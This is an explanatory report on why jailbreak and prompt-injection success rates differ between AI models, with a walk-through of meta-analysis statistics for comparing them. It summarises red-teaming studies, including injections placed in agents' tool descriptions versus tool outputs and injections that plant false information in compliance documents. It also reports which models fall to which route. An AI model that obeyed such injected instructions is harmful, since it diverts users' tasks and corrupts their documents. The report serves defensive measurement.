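# Why attack success differs between AI models, and what an average over models hides

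## What is an attack success rate, and what would it mean to explain its variance?

An attack success rate is the share of attacks on an AI model that work. Testers give a language model requests it should refuse, in a disguised or manipulative form, and count how often it complies. Researchers use the rate to compare models, attacks and defences, and many papers average it over several models to give each attack a single figure.

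An attack's success rate can vary widely between the models in such an average. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small models. One attack, which rewords a request persuasively, worked on 22% of the requests with Llama 2, 36% with Qwen3 and 100% with Vicuna. The mean is 53%, which is not close to any of the three rates. Explaining the variance means finding out what about these models, or about how the testers measured them, makes the rates so different.

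### How a model learns to refuse

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but mostly continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training. Instruction tuning trains the base model on requests paired with good answers, so that it behaves like an assistant. Safety training uses similar techniques to make it decline harmful requests, often by rewarding responses that people prefer and penalising those they don't. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes such training as a way to curb harmful outputs, and adds that attackers can later try to restore the curbed capabilities. At any point the developer can save the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.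 Each saved set is called a checkpoint, and testers run their tests on a particular checkpoint.

A jailbreak is a prompt that an attacker, usually the user, writes to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in fiction, some translate it into a language that is rare in the model's training data, and some add a string of characters found by computer search. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker puts instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or a tool's output, to divert the model from the user's task. (NIST calls this indirect prompt injection.) This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart.

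### From a list of requests to one percentage

A jailbreak test starts from a fixed list of harmful requests; Nguyen and colleagues used 50. The attack turns each request into one or more prompts, the model responds, and a judge decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a simple rule or another model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", defines the judge as a yes-or-no function of the response and the original request. The function leaves out the reworded prompt because the rewording may hide what the attacker wanted.

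An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by a total that varies. Despite the name, that total is usually the number of goals rather than the number of attacks, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A request counts as a success if the attacker got what it asked for, whether the tester allowed one attempt or hundreds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 attempts.

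In real tests too, the success rate can depend on how many times each request is sent. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 requests once, with no attack, it gave no successful responses. When they sent each request 100 times, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. The two rates have different estimands, meaning they estimate different quantities, and neither is wrong.

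To illustrate the averaging with invented numbers, suppose a team tests four models against three attacks, with 100 requests for each pair of model and attack.

| | Role-play | Translation | Persuasion | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 10% | 15% | 10% |
| Model B | 60% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Model C | 10% | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Model D | 45% | 50% | 55% | 50% |
| Attack's average | 30% | 35% | 25% | **30%** |

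An abstract would report the 30% in the corner of the table. Each cell is already an average over 100 requests, so a reader cannot see whether models B and D failed on the same requests, or how many attempts each took. Averaging along the rows makes B and C look identical, although B is weak to role-play and C to translation, and a defender would fix them in different ways. Averaging down the last column then combines A, which resists most attacks, with D, which fails about half the time.

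The same is true of the table from Nguyen and colleagues. With the judge used for the figures above, a Qwen3 model that scores responses against written criteria, the average success rate over all eight attacks is 10% for Llama 2, 23% for Qwen3 and 47% for Vicuna. The grand average is 26.8%. Including the row of requests sent without any attack lowers it to 24.7%, so even the choice of rows should be reported with the average.

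### Treating each model as a study

Medicine has long used meta-analysis to combine separate studies of one question, such as twenty trials of the same drug. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane network's handbook for medical reviews, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) describe most meta-analysis methods as variations on a weighted average, in which more precise studies usually count for more. A reviewer also has to ask whether the trials disagree by more than chance would produce, and if so, why.

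The same reasoning applies if we treat each model as a study. The attack corresponds to the drug, the requests to the patients, and the model's success rate to the trial's result. A meta-analyst who expects trials to differ assumes that each has its own true result, drawn from some distribution, and estimates both the centre and the width of that distribution. For models, this means treating the 10%, 30%, 30% and 50% in the table as four draws from a distribution and measuring its spread (the formulas come later).

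Three things can make two models' results differ.

Sampling noise comes from which requests the test happens to include and from how the model happens to respond, since most models generate text with some randomness. If a model's true rate is 30%, a test on 100 independent requests will typically be off by four or five percentage points, and a test on 50 by six or seven. Models A and C, which scored 5% and 10% under role-play, could easily have the same true rate, but model D, at 45%, must have a higher one.

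Measurement differences arise when testers did not test every model in the same way. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, another such survey, argue that a success rate depends not only on the attack but also on the model, the attack's settings, any defence, the sample of requests and the judge. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, note that most jailbreaks have adjustable settings, such as the template or the number of conversation rounds, and that success varies substantially across them, yet papers report only a few combinations. Two papers can therefore test "the same" attack on different models and get different success rates for reasons unrelated to the models. Using the same judge for every model does not remove the problem, because a judge can make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

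The remaining variation is real difference between the models, which meta-analysts call heterogeneity. It need not be a difference in safety, because Hong and colleagues found that a model can have a low attack success rate when it fails to carry out the disguised request, for example because it cannot decode a scrambled instruction.

Deeks and colleagues divide the disagreement between trials in much the same way, into chance, differences in method, and differences in the patients and treatments. They warn that the last two are very hard to separate in practice and that both are usually present. Someone testing AI models can separate them more easily than someone reviewing drug trials, because a tester with access to the models can give them all the same requests, with the same attack and the same judge, while a reviewer can't rerun old trials on the same patients.

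Explaining the variance means finding a property such that models that share it have similar results. The squared distances of the four model averages in the table from the overall 30% are 400, 0, 0 and 400, which gives a variance of 200. Suppose that A and B had heavy safety training and that C and D had little. The two groups average 20% and 40%, and every model is ten points from its own group's average, so the remaining variance is 100 and safety training "explains" half of the original variance. But there are only three ways to split four models into two pairs, and two of the three give this result, so a random split would probably have explained as much. Such an explanation needs many more models than four, and even then it shows only that the property is correlated with resistance, not that it causes it.

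### Where the analogy is weak

A model's 30% attack success rate mixes the attack's effect with the model's readiness to comply anyway. A drug trial separates the two by comparing treated patients with an untreated control group. The nearest thing to a control here is the same request sent without the attack. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna complied with 24% of these plain requests, while Llama 2 and Qwen3 complied with none.

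The models in a test are also not a random sample. Researchers pick models that they can download or afford, and there is no register of all language models to sample from. Medical reviewers face a similar problem, since trials aren't sampled at random either. Deeks and colleagues describe the assumed distribution as representing ignorance about why results differ, by treating the differences "as if they were random". That is a reasonable working assumption, but it doesn't justify generalising from three small downloadable models to the largest commercial ones.

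The more serious problem is that many models descend from the same base model, whereas separate trials mostly enrol separate patients. Vicuna is a fine-tune of one of Meta's Llama models, so two of the three models in that test are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 public models with the Llama-7B architecture and found six family trees, each descended from one base model. Models can also be related without sharing any weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Testing ten fine-tunes of one base model gives ten results, but only one observation of the effect of that base model's pretraining.

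How much this shrinks the evidence on attacks is unclear, but research on ordinary test questions gives some idea. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that read both images and text, question by question. Their results correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, and the 17 together were statistically equivalent to fewer than about three independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when the companies and architectures differed, so grouping models by family will not remove all of the dependence. Models' weaknesses to attack could overlap more or less than their errors on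 ordinary questions, but counting every model as an independent study surely overstates the evidence.

### Why analysts use log-odds

Success rates are awkward to analyse because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A one-point rise doubles an attacker's successes if the rate starts at 1%, but hardly changes them if it starts at 50%. A statistical model that adds and subtracts percentage points can also predict an impossible rate, such as 110%.

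Log-odds avoid this. For a success rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rate of 10% has odds of one to nine and log-odds of −2.20. A rate of 50% has even odds and log-odds of 0. Adding another 2.20 to the log-odds gives a rate of 90%, and further increases bring the rate closer to 100% without reaching it.

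*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) modeled jailbreak success in log-odds, then converted each model's average back into a probability. The prompts varied in effectiveness with a standard deviation of 1.92 in log-odds, which a single percentage for each model doesn't show. If a typical prompt worked half the time, a prompt one standard deviation more effective would work 87% of the time, and a prompt one standard deviation less effective would work 13% of the time.

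The log-odds scale has drawbacks. Averages taken on it differ from ordinary ones. The midpoint of 10% and 50% in log-odds is −1.10, which converts back to 25%, whereas the ordinary average is 30%. People also find odds hard to read, and Deeks and colleagues suggest calculating on one scale and reporting the result on a more familiar one. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, and such rates are common. Llama 2 scored 0 out of 50 on three of the eight attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried, so an analyst would have to apply a small correction to those results or work from the raw counts of successes and failures.

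## What does an average over models hide?

Some companies use language models to fill in compliance documents, such as chemical safety sheets and customs forms, from papers that suppliers send them. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how easily an attacker could corrupt the results. They ran 3,000 attacks on five models, placing prompt injections in the supplier's paper or at the end of the prompt, and 65.1% succeeded.

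None of the five models has a success rate within nine points of that average. The attacks succeeded 89.7% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 85.5% on Llama-3.1-8B, 83.8% on Mistral-7B, 55.8% on GPT-4o and 10.7% on Claude Sonnet. Each rate comes from 600 attacks, so sampling noise of a few points can't explain these gaps.

The 65.1% also depends heavily on which models the testers chose. Three of the five are small models that anyone can download, and all three did badly. If Watson and colleagues had included only Llama from that group, the average would have been 51%. If they had kept all three and left out Claude, it would have been 79%. Each average is correct for its own list of models, but a company that uses one model learns little from any of them.

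Each model's own success rate is also an average, over different kinds of attack. Watson and colleagues sorted the injections by the attacker's goal. Against Claude, attempts to override an instruction never succeeded. Attempts to break the document's format succeeded 1% of the time, attempts to leak confidential information 2%, and attempts to suppress a required entry 5%, but attempts to insert false information succeeded 45% of the time. False information is probably the worst thing a safety sheet could contain, so the overall rate of 10.7% makes Claude look safer for this work than it is. Against GPT-4o, attempts to insert false information succeeded every time, and attempts to override an instruction succeeded 30% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to change a fact is harder for a model to identify as an attack because it resembles an ordinary correction.

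Two problems make the exact figures less certain. Watson and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever a program found a telltale piece of text in the finished document, but a text search can't distinguish a model that complied from one that repeated the text in a warning. In one case, Claude flagged a planted reference number as suspicious and repeated the number in its warning. The paper also lists the Claude model as Claude 4.6 Sonnet but reports results for Claude Sonnet 5. Neither problem is likely to explain the 79-point gap between Claude and Qwen.

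### The same attack in two places

A reader could rank the models in the compliance test by overall strength, but sometimes the ranking depends on how the attack reaches the model. The clearest evidence comes from *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents, meaning language models that can use tools such as an email client or a payment system.

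An agent reads a tool's description before using the tool and reads its output afterward. An attacker who controls the tool can put an injection in either place. Most tests put the injection in the output and report the resulting success rate as a property of the model.

Sakib and colleagues put the same text in both places and compared the results. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated tasks while exposed to injections meant to divert it. Its four task suites cover banking, the chat program Slack, travel, and office work. For each of 13 models, they changed only the position of the injection and kept its wording, the user's task, the attacker's goal, and the automatic check for success the same.

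Averaged over the 13 models, the attack succeeded 37.5% of the time in tool outputs and 31.5% in tool descriptions. The rates for individual models look very different. From the averages alone, position would seem to matter little, with descriptions slightly safer. Each figure below is the mean over the four suites. The last column shows how many percentage points lower the success rate is when a test uses only tool outputs rather than the more effective position in each suite.

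| Model | Tool output | Tool description | Risk missed by testing outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% | 29.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% | 65.8 |
| Ministral-3B | 16.6% | 19.7% | 3.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 32.0% | 33.7% | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 4.7% | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.3% | 6.7% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 42.3% | 30.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.4% | 44.6% | 5.8 |
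| Qwen3.5-Flash | 48.5% | 31.1% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 50.9% | 46.5% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 27.2% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 61.6% | 53.6% | 0.0 |
| **Mean** | **37.5%** | **31.5%** | **9.1** |

Moving the injection from the output to the description raises the success rate on Gemini-3-Flash from 8.8% to 74.6%, but lowers it on GPT-4.1 from 54.9% to 6.8%. These changes largely cancel in the average. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor (the injection's position) depends on another (the model). An average effect near zero can mean that a factor has no effect, or that it has large opposite effects on different models.

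Sakib and colleagues tested whether the position's effect differed between models by fitting two regressions to all 6,830 attempts. One gave the position the same effect on every model, and the other let the effect vary. If the effect were the same for all models, the statistic that compares the two fits would be around 12, the number of extra parameters in the second regression. It was 1036.4, far beyond chance. An appendix gives 1351.5 with 26 extra parameters, which is also far beyond chance, but 13 models and two positions give (13 − 1) × (2 − 1) = 12 extra parameters, so the main text's figure is the one to cite.

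### How many models change places

The 13 models form 78 pairs. In 35 of them (44.9%), the model that looks safer against injections in tool outputs looks less safe against the same injections in tool descriptions. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, or 39. So for these models, knowing the ranking for tool outputs barely helps predict the ranking for tool descriptions. The share of pairs that switch order ranges from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in the office suite.

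Some of these swaps mean little. Mistral-Small and Llama-3.3-70B differ by only 0.3 points on tool outputs, so a few more attempts could have reversed their order. In the table, 18 of the 35 swapped pairs differ by at least ten points in both positions, and 13 of these 18 large reversals involve Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5.4. The large reversals are the ones that matter to a buyer. For example, attacks succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash one-sixth as often as against GPT-4.1 in one test, but eleven times as often in the other.

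The same few models account for most of the total in the last column of the table. On average, testing only tool outputs misses 9.1 points of risk, but the median across the 13 models is 1.4. Without Gemini-3-Flash the average falls to 4.4, without GPT-5.4 to 7.4, and without both to 2.1. Some of that 2.1 is probably noise, because the larger of two noisy measurements tends to be too high. Testing only tool outputs therefore misses a lot of risk in two models and little or none in most of the others, a difference that the average of 9.1 hides.

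GPT-5.4 is the most worrying case because the attack never succeeded in 403 attempts through tool outputs, but succeeded between 18% and 41% of the time through tool descriptions, depending on the suite. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash had success rates below 10% through tool outputs. A buyer who used that threshold would have accepted only these two models, which have the largest weaknesses that tool-output tests miss.

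An outlier can also come from a fault in the test. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents and reported an average attack success rate of 19.6%, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, but that rate came from runs that hit a spending limit and stopped early, and the researchers warn against reading it as robustness. Removing this model raises the average by only about one percentage point, so nobody could detect the problem from the average. The average also gives a model with 94 runs the same weight as one with 1,977.

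### Can a tester predict the weak position?

If each model had a stable weak position, testers could find it once and use it in later tests. Sakib and colleagues tried this with four suites, leaving out each one in turn. For each model, they found the riskier position from the other three suites, then checked that choice on the fourth.

The predicted position was the more effective one in 40 of 52 cases (76.9%). Attacks placed there succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% when attacks were always placed in tool outputs and 46.5% when they were always placed in the more effective position. Using the prediction therefore achieved about 72% of the possible gain over tool outputs alone.

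The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest because each model contributes four of the 52 cases, leaving only 13 independent units. When Sakib and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for the 6.6-point gain ran from −1.5 to 18.2 points, which includes zero, and the interval for the accuracy ran from 59.6% to 92.3%. Always choosing the tool output would have been right in 34 of the 52 cases, or 65%. Both this figure and the 76.9% count three tied cases as ones where the tool output was the riskier position. The prediction worked in every suite for models with a strong and consistent weakness, such as Gemini-3-Flash, and failed in all four suites for Qwen3-32B, whose two averages are nearly equal.

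When Sakib and colleagues chose the position for a model using only models from other families, the attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time, less often than if they had always used tool outputs. Testing the model directly worked better. Trying just five pairs of tasks in both positions recovered about 73% of the possible gain.

### Defences that protect only one position

Average success rates can also hide differences between models when people use them to choose defences. Sakib and colleagues tested three defences on three models in the banking suite. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 18.1% of the time through tool outputs and 51.1% of the time through tool descriptions.

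Repeating the user's request after the tool output reduced the success rate of attacks through tool outputs to 10.4%. Someone who tested only tool outputs would conclude that this defence stops more than two-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. But attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 54.6% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence, though a difference that small could be noise. Marking untrusted text with delimiters barely changed either rate (17.4% for outputs and 53.9% for descriptions). Both defences act on text that arrives while the agent is working, and the tool description is already in place by then.

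A filter that withholds tools from the agents stopped every attack in both positions. But it also withheld tools the agents needed, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. A comparison based only on attack success would rank this filter first and hide that drop.

### How far the result generalises

Sakib and colleagues used a single injection template and changed only the attacker's goal. The success rate varied even more with the combination of model and goal than with the combination of model and position. Different wordings of the template also succeeded at different rates, between 22% and 58% on a few models that are weak to injections in descriptions. Some of the apparent sensitivity to position could therefore be specific to this template.

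A small replication outside AgentDojo tested four models in four simple scenarios, with 160 attempts in all. Gemini-3-Flash was again far weaker against attacks through tool descriptions, which succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 0% through outputs. GPT-4.1 was again weaker through outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been weaker through outputs in AgentDojo (32%, against 5% through descriptions), was weaker through descriptions in the replication (75%, against 25% through outputs). Four scenarios are too few to say which result is typical. The replication supports the claim that models differ in where they are weak, but it gives less reason to trust the finding about which position is weaker for any particular model.

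### Language and images

Features of an attack other than position can also affect some models more than others. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested 363 jailbreak scenarios on four models that read both text and images. Professional translators put each prompt into Mexican Spanish, and native speakers of each language rated the responses for harm on a five-point scale. An attack counted as successful if the response received any rating above the lowest.

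| Model | English | Spanish | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% | +4.4 |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% | −18.5 |
| **All four** | **27.8%** | **22.6%** | **−5.2** |

On average across models, jailbreaks work a little less well in Spanish than in English, mostly because Pixtral Large becomes less vulnerable. Claude hardly changes, and Qwen Omni becomes more vulnerable. Pixtral Large is the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni is the most vulnerable in Spanish, so a Spanish-language service that used the English results to choose between them would pick Qwen Omni, the more vulnerable of the two in Spanish.

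Different people rated the two languages, which complicates the comparison. If the nine Spanish-speaking raters were more lenient than the nine English-speaking ones, all the Spanish rates would be too low. Ford and colleagues point out that uniform leniency could not reverse the order of two models. But raters could also be more lenient towards one model's style of answer than towards another's, and the design can't rule this out.

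Ford and colleagues' explanation for the pattern is less convincing. They found that persuasive techniques, especially role-play, worked less well in Spanish than in English, while attacks built on a harmful image worked better. They attribute this to safety training that relies mostly on English feedback. But a model that learned to recognise manipulation mainly in English should be easier to manipulate in Spanish, and the persuasive techniques were less effective there. Translation may have made the prompts less persuasive. The researchers consider this but think it unlikely, because it would not explain why the image attacks improved.

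The cancelling effect is even clearer with images. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, which used the same scenarios in English on an earlier generation of models, compared each text-only prompt with a version that included an image. Text-only prompts succeeded slightly more often overall, at 35.0% against 30.3%, according to rates that Ford and colleagues later published. The gap was far larger for GPT-4o, at 30.1% against 8.4%. For Qwen VL Plus, the prompts with an image succeeded more often, at 45.4% against 31.9% for text only. A developer who relied on the average would wrongly conclude that images make little difference to either model.

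Neither of these large image effects lasted in English, where the two models' successors, GPT-5 and Qwen Omni, each had nearly the same rate with and without an image. But the four developers' models ranked in the same order in English in both generations.

The mix of prompts also affects the averages. In Ford and colleagues' analysis, the standard deviation between prompts was 1.74 in log-odds, close to the 1.92 in the earlier study and larger than the spread between the four models. The same model could therefore have quite different attack success rates on two test sets with different shares of highly effective prompts. If some prompts suit one model's weaknesses better than another's, the choice of prompts could also change how the models rank.

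### When the order holds

Some comparisons between models hold even when the attack changes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. The success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the order of the models stayed largely the same as the attempts accumulated. When Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, Claude Opus 4.5 again had the lowest rate, at 2.5%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) no longer had the highest, as Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) overtook it.

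The competition's averages also cover different tasks for different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 16.2% when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% when it used ordinary tools. Three of the other models can't read images, so their averages leave out the screenshot tasks. Without those tasks, Gemini would still have had the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

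Changing the scoring method doesn't always reorder the models either. In the test of eight attacks on three small models described earlier, Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of the attacks depended on how they judged success, but Vicuna had the highest overall attack success rate under every method.

One likely reason Sakib and colleagues found so many reversals is their choice of models. A model that resists nearly everything will rank near the top in any test, and one that resists very little will rank near the bottom. Mistral-Large, for example, had the highest rate for tool outputs and the second highest for descriptions. Reversals occur between models with different strengths. The 13 models included none from Anthropic, whose models had the lowest overall rates in the compliance test, the competition and Ford and colleagues' English results. Including a few of them might have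 lowered the share of swapped pairs, but confirming this would require testing them in both positions.

Even when models keep the same order, the gap between them can change a great deal. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using two attacks. In one, another model repeatedly rewrote the prompt in response to refusals. In the other, it reworded the request once to make it persuasive.

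| Model | Repeated rewriting | Single persuasive rewording | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% | 8.2% |

The models rank in the same order under both attacks, but the gaps between them differ. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are almost level under repeated rewriting, while under a single rewording Fable 5.1's rate is two and a half times Opus 4.8's. The combined rate puts them 2.4 points apart, which doesn't match the gap under either attack. Some of the difference may come from the test, because Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two.

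The models' ranking changed with the subject of the request. Fable 5.1 was the weakest of the three overall, but it was safer than Opus 4.8 on requests that endanger children. The combined attack success rate for those requests was about 5% for each of the Fable models and 10.8% for Opus 4.8.

A low average can also hide one attack that nearly always works, and an attacker who finds it has no reason to use the others. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 jailbreaks on ten models with the same judge and the same requests. GPT-5.1 had an average rate of 29.5%, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest average, 9.1%, and half of the attacks never worked on it, but one succeeded 82% of the time.

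## How can the spread between models be measured?

Meta-analysts use four quantities to measure how much separate results disagree: Q, τ², I² and the prediction interval. All four work for attacks on language models as well as for drug trials. The usual starting point is the random-effects model, which describes how each result arises:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i

y_i is the result measured on AI model i, and μ is the mean of the true results across models of this kind. u_i is model i's true result minus that mean, and e_i is the sampling noise in its test. The between-model variance, τ², is the variance of the u_i. The variance of e_i, written v_i, depends mostly on how many attacks the testers ran, and an analyst can estimate it from the test's counts. The standard version assumes that u_i and e_i are independent and normally distributed.

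If τ² is set to zero, every true result is the same and the measurements differ only because of noise. *An Overview of Meta-Analytic Methods for Economic Research* (Haghnejad and Farahati, 2024) calls this the fixed-effect model. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) argues that researchers in medicine and the social sciences can seldom assume that true results are the same, except where there is no effect in any study. This is no easier to assume for language models, because they respond so differently to the same attack.

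The result y_i can be either a model's attack success rate in log-odds or the change in those log-odds when the tester alters the attack. The example below uses the change.

### Thirteen models, two positions

The following calculation was made for this report from the banking results in the appendix of Sakib and colleagues, who put the same injection either in a tool's description or in its output. For each model, the effect of position is a log odds ratio, which is the log-odds of success through the description minus the log-odds of success through the output. Zero means that position makes no difference, and a positive value means that the description is the riskier position.

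Against GPT-4.1, for example, the attack succeeded in 4 of 45 attempts through the description and 26 of 45 through the output. The odds of success are 4/41 and 26/19, so the odds ratio is 0.071 and its natural logarithm is −2.64. The sampling variance of a log odds ratio is roughly the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts, 1/4 + 1/41 + 1/26 + 1/19 = 0.37. The standard error is the square root of this variance, 0.60.

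Readers can calculate the counts from the percentages and numbers of attempts in the appendix. GPT-5.4 had no successful attacks through outputs, so its odds ratio needs the usual correction for zeros, which adds 0.5 to each of the four counts.

| Model | Successes, description | Successes, output | Log odds ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4 of 45 | 26 of 45 | −2.64 | 0.60 |
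| Llama-3.3-70B | 15 of 144 | 63 of 144 | −1.90 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 45 | 20 of 45 | −1.86 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 45 | 25 of 45 | −0.82 | 0.43 |
| Mistral-Large | 21 of 45 | 25 of 45 | −0.36 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16 of 45 | 19 of 45 | −0.28 | 0.43 |
| Ministral-3B | 16 of 45 | 16 of 45 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 of 45 | 23 of 45 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Small | 19 of 45 | 15 of 45 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
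| Qwen3-32B | 85 of 144 | 71 of 144 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 59 of 144 | 41 of 144 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 112 of 144 | 8 of 144 | 4.09 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26 of 144 | 0 of 144 | 4.17 | 1.43 |

### Q: do the models differ by more than chance?

The statistician William Cochran proposed Q in *The combination of estimates from different experiments* (1954). The analyst gives each model a weight w_i = 1/v_i, so that precise results count for more, and calculates the weighted mean m. Then

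Q = Σ w_i (y_i − m)²

Cochran's Q is the sum of each model's squared distance from the mean, with the distance measured in that model's standard errors. If all k models had the same true effect, Q would average about k − 1 and roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

For the 13 models, Q is about 183. If the models differed only by noise, Q would average about 12 and exceed 21 only one time in twenty. Gemini-3-Flash contributes 95 of the 183 and Llama-3.3-70B another 37. GPT-5.4 has the largest effect in the table but contributes only 8 because its standard error is large.

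Q is a poor measure of how much models differ because it grows with the number of models and the number of attempts on each. The Q test can also miss real differences when there are few models. Higgins and López-López (2025) warn in *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* that the test has low statistical power in most meta-analyses. A team that tests four models and finds no significant Q hasn't shown that the four are alike.

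### τ²: how far apart are they?

Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird showed how to turn Q into an estimate of the between-model variance in *Meta-analysis in clinical trials* (1986):

τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i)

The numerator is the part of Q that noise doesn't account for, and the denominator converts it into the units of a variance. If the result is negative, the analyst sets it to zero. In the example, the numerator is 171.4 and the denominator is 77.7, so τ² is about 2.2 and τ, its square root, is about 1.5.

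Because τ is in log-odds, it can be converted into changes in the odds of success. If the true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation (τ) of 1.5, moving the injection multiplies or divides the odds of success by at least 2.7 for half of all models, and by at least 4.4 for about a third.

The DerSimonian–Laird formula is easy to check by hand, but Higgins and López-López note that statisticians now prefer other estimators. One of these, the Paule–Mandel estimator, includes τ² in the weights and adjusts it until the weighted squared distances add up to k − 1. For the 13 models it gives about 3.4, so the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of 2.2 may well be too low. Because the estimates can differ this much, a meta-analysis should name the estimator it used.

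### What the pooled estimate leaves out

Once τ² is known, the analyst recalculates the mean with weights of 1/(v_i + τ²). This makes the weights more equal, because even a very precise test of one model covers only that model. The two Qwen models' share of the total weight falls from 38% when the weights depend only on noise to 17% when τ² is included.

The pooled effect of the injection's position across the 13 models is a log odds ratio of about 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.84 to 0.87), which is an odds ratio of 1.0 (0.43 to 2.4). Someone who saw only these figures would find no evidence that position matters and might reasonably test only one position. For Gemini-3-Flash, that could mean reporting a success rate of 6% when an attacker could achieve 78% with the other position.

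Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter illustrate the same problem with two sets of studies. One is a real meta-analysis of eight trials with consistent results. The other is an invented set of 80 studies with widely scattered effects, which they constructed to have the same mean and confidence interval. A reader who sees only the mean and its interval can't tell the two sets apart.

The confidence interval is narrow in such cases because it describes only the uncertainty about the mean. Testing more models makes it narrower, however much the models differ. If Sakib and colleagues had tested 130 models with the same spread, the interval would extend only about 0.27 on either side of the mean, and the case that position is irrelevant would look stronger.

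### The prediction interval: what will the next model do?

A buyer or developer usually wants to know about one particular model, often one that was not in the test. Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval for this purpose, which gives the range in which the true effect for a new, comparable study should fall:

pooled effect ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the pooled effect, and t comes from a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. Since τ² is inside the square root, the interval stays wide when the models really differ, no matter how many the testers include.

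For the 13 models, SE is 0.44 and t is 2.20, so the interval runs from about −3.4 to 3.4, or from 0.03 to 31 in odds ratios. If injections in tool outputs succeed 40% of the time against a new model, the interval for the success rate through tool descriptions is 2% to 95%. With 130 models and the same τ², the interval would still run from about −3 to 3 in log odds ratios. Position could therefore matter greatly for an untested model, in either direction.

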